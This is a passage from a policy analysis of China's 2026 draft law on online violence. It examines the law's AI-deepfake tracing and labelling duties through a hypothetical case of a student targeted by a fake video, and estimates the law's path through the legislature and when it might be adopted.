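| Deep Synthesis Provisions | AI tool providers, their technical suppliers and users | Offering or using the tool; finding illegal content | Verify users, label output, keep logs, report | None of their own; officials can suspend functions of a risky service |
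| Generative AI Measures | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Offering the service; discovering illegal content or use | Label, stop generation, correct the model, act against the user, report | Existing laws; otherwise a warning or suspension of the service |
| Labelling Measures | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Generating or distributing AI content, abusive or not | Add, check and preserve labels | None of their own |

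#### Labelling, brought in by reference

Article 13(3) leaves labelling techniques to "relevant state provisions", which for now means mainly the Labelling Measures and their technical standard. The CAC could therefore change what the law required of platforms by revising its own Measures.

The reference to labels in Article 13(3) still raises the legal rank of labelling, which now rests on a normative document without penalties. It is less clear whether this extends to harmless content. The article mentions labels as part of the work against online violence, so a platform that failed to label a harmless AI-generated video could argue that the law did not apply. A regulator could reply that labels are useful against abuse only if platforms apply them to all AI-generated content.

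#### A ban in a law

When the CAC proposed rules for AI companions in December 2025, it had to base them on general laws. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei, 贾维恒 and 龙继伟, of the law firm Han Kun, 2026) pointed out that China had no law specifically about AI. Article 31(4) would put a ban on one harmful use of AI into a law passed by the legislature, though it would not give China an AI-specific law.

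Article 31(4) adds less to existing law than it may appear to. The Civil Code has protected people's likenesses against forgery with information technology since 2021, so it already protects the target of a face-swapped video. Article 31(4) goes further mainly by covering AI abuse that doesn't copy anyone's face, such as a thousand machine-written insults, and by covering organisations as well as people.

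#### Tracing tied to abuse

Tracing is the most clearly new duty. A platform that found an abusive AI video could satisfy the older rules by dealing with it, keeping records and reporting it. The draft would also require the platform to find out where the video came from. The older rules already provide information that would help, because AI services must verify users and keep logs, and labelled files carry the name of the service that made them.

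#### Victims and fines

Unlike the AI rules, the draft puts duties about AI and remedies for victims in the same law. Article 37 connects the two by making an injunction depend on the platform's failure to take the required measures. A victim could therefore use a platform's failure to act on an obvious deepfake as part of their evidence.

Under Article 13(3), the platform would report to the authorities but would have no duty to tell the victim what its trace found. She might know that the platform had identified the source and still be unable to sue.

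The draft's maximum fines are 20 and 100 times the 100,000 yuan maximum in the CAC's algorithm rules. The difference is much smaller for leaving illegal content online, because the Cybersecurity Law already punishes it. That law's penalties for a range of violations rose on 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer. A higher fine would matter most for failing to trace, which the older rules do not clearly punish.

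### A fake video reposted by 300 accounts

A university student has holiday photographs on a public social media page. A classmate uses a Chinese app to turn them into a fake sexual video of her and posts it with her name. By midnight, 300 accounts have reposted it, most with insults.

#### Under the existing rules

Under the Deep Synthesis Provisions, the app's provider should have caught the video in its content checks. If it missed the video, it should at least have a log linked to the classmate's verified identity. Once the provider learns of the video, the Generative AI Measures require it to correct the model and act against the classmate's account.

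The social media platform must remove the video because pornography is illegal, whether or not it is labelled. Because many accounts are attacking one person, the 2024 Provisions also require the platform to act urgently and help her save evidence.

The student can sue the classmate under the Civil Code. The criminal law scholar Liu Xianquan (刘宪权, 2026) argues in *人工智能时代深度伪造行为的刑法规制* that making and spreading a sexual deepfake can amount to defamation, but not to the more heavily punished crime of forcible indecency and insult. The 2023 Guiding Opinions would support a heavier sentence within the range for defamation, both because the classmate used AI and because the story was sexual.

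The 300 accounts that reposted the video are a harder problem. Liu Xianquan would not apply criminal law to people who spread a deepfake with "indirect intent", meaning they foresaw the harm and did not care whether it happened. This could exclude many of the reposters, who may have suspected the video was fake but found it funny. It is a reasonable limit on prison sentences, but it would leave the student relying on civil claims against strangers.

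Those claims are expensive. Beijing News described another woman, Jiang Yuan, who learned that she would have to sue a platform to identify one anonymous account, and that a lawyer would charge 5,000 yuan for the suit. At that price, identifying all 300 would cost 1.5 million yuan. One lawsuit might cover several accounts more cheaply, but hardly any student could afford to pursue them all.

#### Under the draft

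The attack would meet the draft's definition of online violence because the reposts are concentrated, target an individual, and infringe her reputation and likeness. The platform would have to stop recommending the video, recheck abnormal accounts, and take the material down. Article 13(3) would also require the platform to trace the video.

If the file still has its metadata, the platform could read the app's name and the video's number, and its own records would show which account posted the video first. The authorities could then ask the app's operator which verified user generated the video with that number. If both sets of records led to the classmate, the student would have much stronger evidence than screenshots, provided the police or a court gave her access to it.

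Deleting abusive material could make it harder to trace, and the data that Article 17 would require platforms to save may not be enough. Wang Shuwen, the victims' lawyer, told Beijing News that platforms should also keep the time of posting, the account's unique identifier, the location of its IP address and, for AI-made material, the original file. A compressed copy might show the video but lack the metadata needed to trace it.

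Two items of Article 31 would apply to the classmate. The fourth covers the use of AI, and the third covers the unlawful processing of personal information that someone has made public, such as the holiday photographs. The third item would partly fill a gap that Liu Xianquan sees in the Criminal Law, where the crime of infringing personal information does not cover illegal *use*. That crime may not fit the classmate, who did not steal or sell the photographs. The draft would ban the conduct without extending the crime to cover it. Liu Xianquan wants the crime to include illegal use and to clearly cover biometric information.

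If one person controlled many of the 300 accounts, the second item of Article 31, on manipulating multiple accounts, would also apply. According to An Ranran's report, the regulator could fine the operator of an influential account, such as a celebrity blogger, 100,000 to 500,000 yuan, in addition to limiting or closing the account. For everyone else, the draft still relies heavily on account restrictions. Yin Bo, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told An that the draft does not do enough about attacks with many participants, and that holding participants responsible requires more detailed rules.

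### The same video posted once

In another version of this example, the classmate posts the video from one account. Forty people see it, including several of the student's friends, but nobody reposts it. The video may hurt the student almost as much, but the post is neither concentrated nor sustained, so the classmate has probably not committed online violence. In that case, Article 31(4) does not apply, even though the classmate used AI in the same way.

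The platform's duties under Article 13(3), by contrast, begin when there is a risk of an attack. A fake sexual video with a real student's name attached is very likely to attract one, so the platform could have to trace and report it at once. The platform would then have duties under the draft even though the video's maker had not yet violated the draft.

The student would have to rely on older law. The platform would have to remove the video as pornography, the app would have to deal with the classmate's account, and the student could sue for infringement of her likeness and reputation. If she wanted an injunction, Article 997 of the Civil Code would be a safer basis than Article 37 of the draft, which covers only online violence.

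In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance to lower courts on civil disputes over AI misuse, including face-swapped videos and cloned voices. Sun Media (商傳媒, 2026) reported in *中國重拳打擊AI深偽濫用* that judges must take the guidance into account. Si Yanli, a deputy head of the court's research office, said cheap face-swapping tools had made ordinary people potential targets. The guidance does not require a crowd of attackers, so it suits a case involving a single video better than the draft does.

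Yin warned against reading "concentrated" too strictly, because online violence can also build up from scattered "micro-violence" over a long period. A looser reading would help someone who received one fake picture a month for a year, but it would not obviously help the student with one video.

AI also makes the number of posts a worse measure of harm. A recommendation system can show one post to 200,000 people, which may hurt the victim far more than 300 reposts in a small forum. One person can also now post as much abuse as a crowd. Song Jiu, who submitted comments on the draft to the CAC, told Beijing News that automation and AI had cut the cost of running many accounts almost to zero. The draft can probably deal with one person running many accounts, but it is less clear how it would deal with a single post that reaches a huge audience.

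### Whether AI companies are network service providers

Articles 11 to 13 seem to be written for social platforms, since they refer to accounts, posts, comments and recommendations. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on Anti-Cyber Violence Law* (2026) lists the regulated businesses as internet and telecom infrastructure and platforms for user-generated content, with no category for AI developers.

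"Network service provider" is a broad term, however, and could cover an online image generator, which provides a service over a network. Many AI apps also let users publish what they make, and such an app would have a platform's duties at least for its public pages. It is harder to apply those duties to a tool that sends a picture to one user and has no feed, comments or followers. Such a tool could refuse a request or search its logs, but a duty to stop recommending a picture would have no effect because the tool doesn't recommend pictures.

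The police ministry's cybercrime bill is clearer than the draft because it names AI generation services and gives them their own duties to detect and stop abuse. The CAC may have thought separate duties unnecessary, since its own rules already bind those services. But if the draft's duties applied only to platforms, a company whose AI service generated the abuse could face lighter penalties than the platform that hosted it.

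Civil liability is also unsettled. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, an article published by the Shanghai Law Society in October, Xu Wei (徐伟, 2026) writes that scholars disagree widely about when generative AI providers should be liable. Some would hold providers liable only if they are at fault, some would presume fault, and others would hold them liable regardless of fault. According to Xu, Chinese courts had found providers liable for infringing intellectual property, but not yet for infringing personality rights.

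Xu would also limit what providers pay. Xu argues that most AI output reaches only the user who asked for it, and that the provider is usually careless rather than malicious. Under this approach, providers should not compensate victims for harm that occurs after the content has left the service, and should not normally pay for mental suffering. Almost all the harm to the student came from the 300 reposts, so the app's provider would owe her very little. Xu suggests that, instead of apologizing, a provider send a correction to users who saw the false content.

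This division makes sense for a chatbot that invents a scandal about someone in a private conversation. It makes less sense for an app that makes sexual videos from photographs, because spreading the videos is an obvious purpose and the harm is easy to foresee.

### "Corresponding measures"

The draft does not define the "corresponding measures" in Article 13(3). They probably include the warnings, limits on reach, suspended updates and visible risk labels listed in the preceding paragraph, since Article 13(3) builds on it. Article 16 has a separate, harsher list, including deletion and account closure, for cases where the platform has found online violence information.

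Keeping the two lists apart would protect lawful speech. Platforms could stop recommending an AI-generated parody that *might* provoke abuse while a moderator reviewed it, but the parody would stay online. If platforms treated "corresponding measures" as permission to delete, the threshold for removal would in effect be lower for AI-generated content. Readers of the Reuters report could easily interpret the draft this way, because the report lists tracing, reporting, removing and blocking in one sentence about AI content.

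According to An's article, legal staff from the video platform Douyin said at a seminar in late 2024 that they struggled to separate reasonable criticism from online violence, and that there was no clear standard for how large an attack had to be to count. Yin acknowledged these difficulties but thought the draft required a regular system of risk control, not perfect results. Detailed rules could put that into practice by matching the measure to the likely harm. For example, they could require platforms to block a fake intimate video immediately, but only to pause recommendations of a political cartoon.

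### Tracing without a label

If a file has lost its metadata, the platform can still search its records for the earliest upload and check who registered the account that posted it.

That search works equally well whether the video came from a foreign service or a downloadable open-weight model. A model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no company log, and a foreign company may have a log but no duty to follow Chinese labelling rules or answer a Chinese platform. In both cases, the video probably can't be traced to the tool that made it, but it can still be traced to the first Chinese account that posted it.

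For most victims, identifying the person responsible matters more than identifying the software, so tracing accounts may be more useful than tracing AI tools, although the labelling rules concentrate on the tools. False registration makes accounts harder to trace. Zhu Wei told Beijing News that much online violence comes from accounts created in bulk, many of which have not met the real-name requirement. The first person to upload a video may also have copied it from a foreign messaging group, in which case the platform would find someone who spread the video but not the person who made it.

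Article 13(3) requires platforms to "carry out" tracing, but not to succeed at it. That is sensible, but a platform could do very little and report that it had tried. The regulator could set minimum steps, such as preserving the original file, finding the earliest copy on the service and sending any remaining metadata to the authorities within a day.

#### Tracing critics

The same search can also identify people who have abused no one. The Next Web pointed out that systems for logging, tracing and blacklisting users give the authorities a fuller picture of who is saying what. It also reported that the question-and-answer site Zhihu had moved to curb anonymous accounts in anticipation of the rules.

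This concern also applies to people who use AI to translate or illustrate what they say, or to disguise their voices, sometimes because they are afraid of being recognised. A worker who used a synthetic voice to describe unsafe conditions at a named factory could attract hundreds of angry comments about its owner. A platform might see AI content, a target and a growing crowd, then trace the worker. Limiting traces to threats, automated attacks and apparent fakes of real people would protect that worker without weakening the student's case.

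### The penalty for failing to trace

None of the published summaries mentions a separate fine for breaking Article 13(3). An and CMS describe only the general scale of fines for platforms.

If the general fines cover all of Article 13, a platform that ignored an AI-made attack could be fined up to 2 million yuan, or 10 million after a suicide or a similar tragedy. If they cover only some of the article's duties, the regulator might have to rely on Article 16's duty to remove online violence information. A platform that quickly deleted the student's video but never looked for its source might then face no fine, and tracing would depend mostly on the CAC's inspections.

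The grounds Xinhua reported for punishing individuals more heavily under the draft do not include using AI, but the Guiding Opinions treat it as a reason for a heavier sentence. An attacker working alone with an image generator could therefore break Article 31(4) without facing a harsher penalty under the draft for using AI, though a criminal court could still apply the Opinions.

Yin suggested clarifying when a violation counts as serious and linking fines to a platform's revenue. The second change would influence large companies more, because even a 10 million yuan fine may cost them less than a good tracing system.

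### Whether the law should single out AI

The case for separate AI clauses is that deepfakes are convincing and easy to make. Liu Xianquan argues that they deceive people more effectively than text because viewers instinctively believe what they see, and that almost anyone can now make them with simple tools. Wang Shuwen's firm sees deepfakes, sexual rumours and the sharing of intimate images as connected forms of gender-based violence, in which victims struggle to identify attackers and keep evidence. A tracing duty helps those victims more than another general ban on insults would.

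Liu Xianquan also describes harm to people who never appear in a fake. In his hypothetical example, viewers once had good reason to be 90% confident in a video of an official taking a bribe. If deepfakes reduce that figure to 50%, the chance of wrongly believing the video rises from 10% to 50%, and even a genuine recording becomes weak evidence. Victims face this problem too, since someone with authentic footage of harassment may have to prove that AI did not make it. Reliable records of where a file came from might solve this, but a rule about insults cannot.

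Liu Xianquan nevertheless favors restraint: he would interpret and adjust existing crimes, give service providers different levels of responsibility, and leave room for technology and lawful expression. His analysis of sexual deepfakes weakens the case for a special ban, because defamation already covers the worst conduct. A crude fake made by hand can also ruin someone's life, and its victim equally needs the platform to find the source.

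The draft requires platforms to trace sources only when they find a risk involving AI, so a platform might have to decide whether a video is fake before it knows whether it must look for the person who posted it. It may be best to separate tracing from labeling and the duty to correct a model. Those two measures make sense only for AI, but tracing would be more useful as a duty for every serious attack, whatever software the attacker used.

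## August to December 2026: public comment and the path to adoption

The CAC took comments on the draft law from 29 July to 28 August 2026. People could email an address set up for the draft or post a letter to the CAC's internet law bureau in Beijing. The CAC did not promise to reply or to publish a summary of the comments. As of 5 December, it does not appear to have released even the number it received.

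### What people asked for

Most of what is known about the comments comes from people who told journalists what they had sent. Beijing News reported on Song Jiu, an internet user with no legal training who read the draft on the day it came out. Song saw many posts welcoming the law but few about what specific articles should say. She had an AI model summarise the draft and check which of her ideas had some basis in existing rules, then posted six suggestions and invited other users to add theirs.

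Many replied with accounts of what had happened to them, and Song tried to turn these into changes to the text. She emailed a revised list of six suggestions to the CAC on 13 August.

Song had wondered whether the law should set a standard for the compensation individual attackers pay, since it is specific about fines for platforms. A fixed minimum would help victims who can prove that someone attacked them but not how much of their suffering that person caused. It could also be unfair to someone who joined a pile-on with one mild insult, unless the amount depended on each person's part in the attack.

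Lawyers who represent victims asked for more technical changes. Wang Shuwen's firm, for example, wanted the law to name the sharing of intimate images and wanted platforms to keep fuller records. According to Beijing News, legal scholars focused more on how the law would fit with existing laws and where it should leave room for free expression.

Most of the requests Beijing News described would make the law stronger or easier to use. Wang Zhihao, the animal-welfare campaigner, was unusual in asking for limits on what platforms remove. The newspaper's choice of interviewees may partly explain this pattern. Platforms have good reason to ask for lighter duties, but they can do so privately, and none seems to have published a submission.

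In its *Call for Comments* (2026), USITO, a trade group that represents American technology companies in China, invited its members to comment on the draft. Its summary highlights the rules on identity checks, monitoring, evidence and complaints, all of which would cost companies money. The page does not include any resulting comments.

No submission from a rights organisation appears to be public either. Human Rights Watch has criticised the police ministry's separate cybercrime bill in detail, and several of its objections would also apply to the online violence draft.

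### Who can still change the text

The CAC can rewrite any part of the draft before passing it on. A bill written by a ministry-level body normally goes next to the State Council, where the Ministry of Justice reviews it and consults other departments. The State Council's executive meeting, chaired by the premier, then approves the bill and sends it to the NPCSC. The State Council stage would be a good point to settle the overlap between the CAC's draft and the police ministry's bill, since both departments would have to agree on a text.

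Other bodies can submit bills too. The agenda that Xinhua published for the NPCSC's November 2026 session included a renewable energy bill from a committee of the National People's Congress and a criminal procedure bill from the Council of Chairpersons, the group of NPCSC leaders that sets the agenda. Nobody has announced who will submit the draft law on online violence, but the State Council is the most likely to do so.

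China's Legislation Law normally requires three readings of a bill. The NPCSC can vote after two if there is broad agreement, or after one if the bill is very narrow or changes only part of an existing law. In November 2026, for instance, the State Council submitted a package of amendments to 15 laws, and Xinhua reported that the package went to a vote at the end of the same session.

After a session, the NPCSC normally publishes the bills it has discussed and takes comments for at least 30 days, although the Council of Chairpersons can decide not to publish one. People who missed the CAC's deadline should therefore have another chance to comment. They could also compare the new text with the July draft to see what the CAC and the State Council changed.

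| Stage | Who can change the text | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Revision after the July draft | The CAC, with other departments | Nothing until a later version appears |
| State Council review | The Ministry of Justice and the State Council | An announcement that the executive meeting has approved the bill |
| First reading | NPCSC members propose changes | The bill, with a new comment period |
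| Between readings | The Constitution and Law Committee, with the NPCSC's legislative staff | Often a second draft; later, a report on the main changes |
| Final vote | NPCSC members can ask for last changes before voting | The adopted law |
| Promulgation | Nobody; the president signs the order | The official text and its start date |

The National People's Congress's Constitution and Law Committee probably has the most influence over a bill once it reaches the legislature. The committee collects suggestions from NPCSC members, local authorities and the public, then proposes a revised text. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* includes the committee's report on the 2025 amendment, which gives an idea of how much can change at this stage.

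The committee added an article on AI to that amendment after the first reading. It also deleted the word "may" from a clause on closing websites and revoking licences, which made those penalties mandatory. A similar deletion could matter a great deal in the draft law on online violence, because so much of it depends on the regulator's discretion.

CAC officials attended the committee's article-by-article review of the Cybersecurity Law amendment, so a drafting department can keep defending its text after handing over the bill. The committee's report attributes suggestions only to "some" members, departments or members of the public, so even if the committee adopted one of Song's ideas, she might never know whether her email had contributed.

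The Communist Party leadership can intervene at any stage. The NPCSC's 2026 work plan requires legislators to report major legislative questions to the Party's Central Committee. Outsiders seldom learn what those questions are or how the leadership answers them.

### A subject on the 2026 plan, not a named bill

CMS describes the draft as in line with the NPCSC's legislative plan for 2026. That is correct, but the plan commits the NPCSC to very little. The NPCSC's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) sorts legislation into three lists:

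- 15 bills whose review would continue from earlier sessions, including three that had already passed
- 19 bills due for a first reading
- preparatory projects, on which drafting should continue

Online violence is on the preparatory list. That list includes 22 laws to write or amend, such as a telecommunications law and an amendment to the Lawyers Law. It also includes four broader subjects without naming any bill: the tax and fiscal system, support for agriculture, "governing online violence", and the healthy development of AI. The departments responsible are to press on with research and drafting, and the NPCSC will schedule reviews "as circumstances allow".

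The CAC met the plan's requirement by publishing a draft in July. The plan did not require a bill to be ready for the legislature in 2026, so the lack of a first reading by early December does not mean the draft has missed a deadline.

The plan also treats AI as a separate subject. If China later writes a general law on AI, the NPCSC may have to decide whether duties such as tracing and labelling belong in that law or in the law on online violence.

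A preparatory project can still move quickly. The Lawyers Law amendment was on the same list, but the NPCSC was already considering it in June, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch*, and it was back on the agenda in August. A revision of the National Defence Mobilisation Law was on none of the three lists but reached its second reading in August. The plan lets the NPCSC take up unlisted bills that the leadership considers necessary, including on defence and national security.

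A firmer listing does not guarantee speed either. ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reviewed 16 draft laws due to go to the NPCSC under the 2025 plan. Four were still pending in June 2026. The firm found that delayed projects usually raised complex policy questions. One of the four was a finance law, the only entirely new law among the 16. The draft law on online violence is also entirely new, and it affects the work of police, courts, schools and several ministries.

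The 2026 plan does not name the police ministry's cybercrime bill or its subject. However, NPC Observer lists the bill in Category II of the NPCSC's five-year plan, the category for bills that legislators will take up when conditions are ripe.

### No first reading by 5 December 2026

The NPCSC met twice between the draft's publication and early December, and the agenda of neither session included a bill on online violence.

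The NPC Standing Committee's first session of this period ran from 25 to 28 August. 第一财经's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议8月25日至28日在京举行* (2026) listed the proposed agenda a week earlier, and NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) counted ten legislative bills on it. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), published on the opening day, described bills on subjects such as health insurance, farmland, bankruptcy and road traffic. The draft law on online violence was not on the agenda, which is not surprising because the CAC was taking comments on it until the session's last day.

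The NPCSC's November session is better evidence of the draft's progress because it began more than two months after the consultation closed. The session ran from 2 to 6 November and had six bills carried over from earlier sessions and several new ones, none of them on online violence. As of 5 December, there were also no reports that the State Council had approved the draft.

One bill at that session could still help victims of online violence before the draft law passes, by giving prosecutors a clearer legal basis for public-interest litigation. Prosecutors in Hangzhou brought a suit of this kind against six doxxers in 2025. The Council of Chairpersons sent the bill to a vote on 6 November.

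The next opportunity would be a session in late December. In 2025 the Council of Chairpersons announced the December session on 15 December, and the session ran from 22 to 27 December, according to Xinhua's *Top legislature schedules session for December* (2025). If the 2026 timetable is similar, the agenda will appear in mid-December.

A State Council announcement would probably be the first sign that the draft law is advancing. The State Council's executive meeting approved an amendment to the central bank law on 21 May 2026, according to ADVANT Nctm, and the NPCSC considered central bank reform at its June session. If the State Council approved the draft law on online violence, the NPCSC could take it up just as quickly or leave it for a later session.

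The NPCSC's plan for 2027 should offer another clue. The Council of Chairpersons approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it in April 2026. If the 2027 plan moves online violence from the preparatory list to the bills due for a first reading, the draft will be much more likely to reach the NPCSC that year.

### How long earlier rules took

Related laws and rules offer some guidance on timing, although their drafts became public at different stages. The CAC published drafts of the 2024 Provisions and the Cybersecurity Law amendment. The public first saw the original Cybersecurity Law and the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law after the NPCSC's first reading of each.

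| Text | First public draft | First reading | Adoption | In force | From public draft to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | July 2015 | June 2015 | 7 November 2016 | 1 June 2017 | 16 months |
| Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law | October 2021 | October 2021 | 2 September 2022 | 1 December 2022 | 10 months |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | September 2022 | September 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 37 months |
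| 2024 Provisions | 7 July 2023 | Not needed | 25 December 2023 | 1 August 2024 | 5 months |
| Cybercrime bill | 31 January 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | – | – | – |
| Draft law on online violence | 29 July 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | – | – | – |

The 2024 Provisions are the closest match to the draft law in subject, but they are of little use for predicting its timing, because the CAC could adopt them as a departmental rule without going to the legislature. Even so, almost six months passed between their adoption and publication, perhaps partly because three other departments had to agree.

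The Cybersecurity Law amendment is a better comparison, since the CAC wrote it and then needed the NPCSC to pass it. The CAC published its draft in September 2022 and a new version in March 2025. The NPCSC took up the amendment in September 2025 and passed it within two months. The July 2026 draft may therefore spend much longer with the CAC and the State Council than with the legislature, and the CAC could publish another version before the draft goes further.

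The legislature can also pass a new law quickly. A bill on cross-border corruption had its first reading in late August 2026, and the Council of Chairpersons sent it to a vote on 6 November, about ten weeks later. But the corruption bill was already on the list for a first reading in 2026, and the National Supervisory Commission, China's top anti-corruption body, had submitted it.

The fraud law, one of Liu Yanhong's models for a law on online violence, was also entirely new and passed less than a year after its first reading. But the NPCSC's own legislative staff led the drafting, so the bill did not have to go from a ministry to the legislature.

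A ministry-level draft can reach the NPCSC within months, as the finance law did. The financial regulators published it for comment on 20 March 2026, according to ADVANT Nctm, and NPC Observer reported that it was before the NPCSC in June. At that pace, the draft law on online violence would have been ready for the November session. But the finance bill was first on the list of bills due for a first reading in 2026, and it had already been delayed from the previous year's plan.

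Adoption seems more likely in the second half of 2027 or later than in the spring, because there was no sign of State Council approval by 5 December. A first reading in late December would allow adoption in the spring if everything went smoothly. The law would probably take effect some months after adoption, because platforms would need time to change their systems and the CAC would have to write the standards for classifying abuse.

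This is a rough estimate because a handful of cases can't establish a normal timetable, especially when they include an amendment, a departmental rule and laws with different sponsors. Most of them also passed, which makes the process look faster and more certain than it is. The cybercrime bill was on the NPCSC's annual plans for five years before the public saw a draft, and ten months later it had still not had a first reading.
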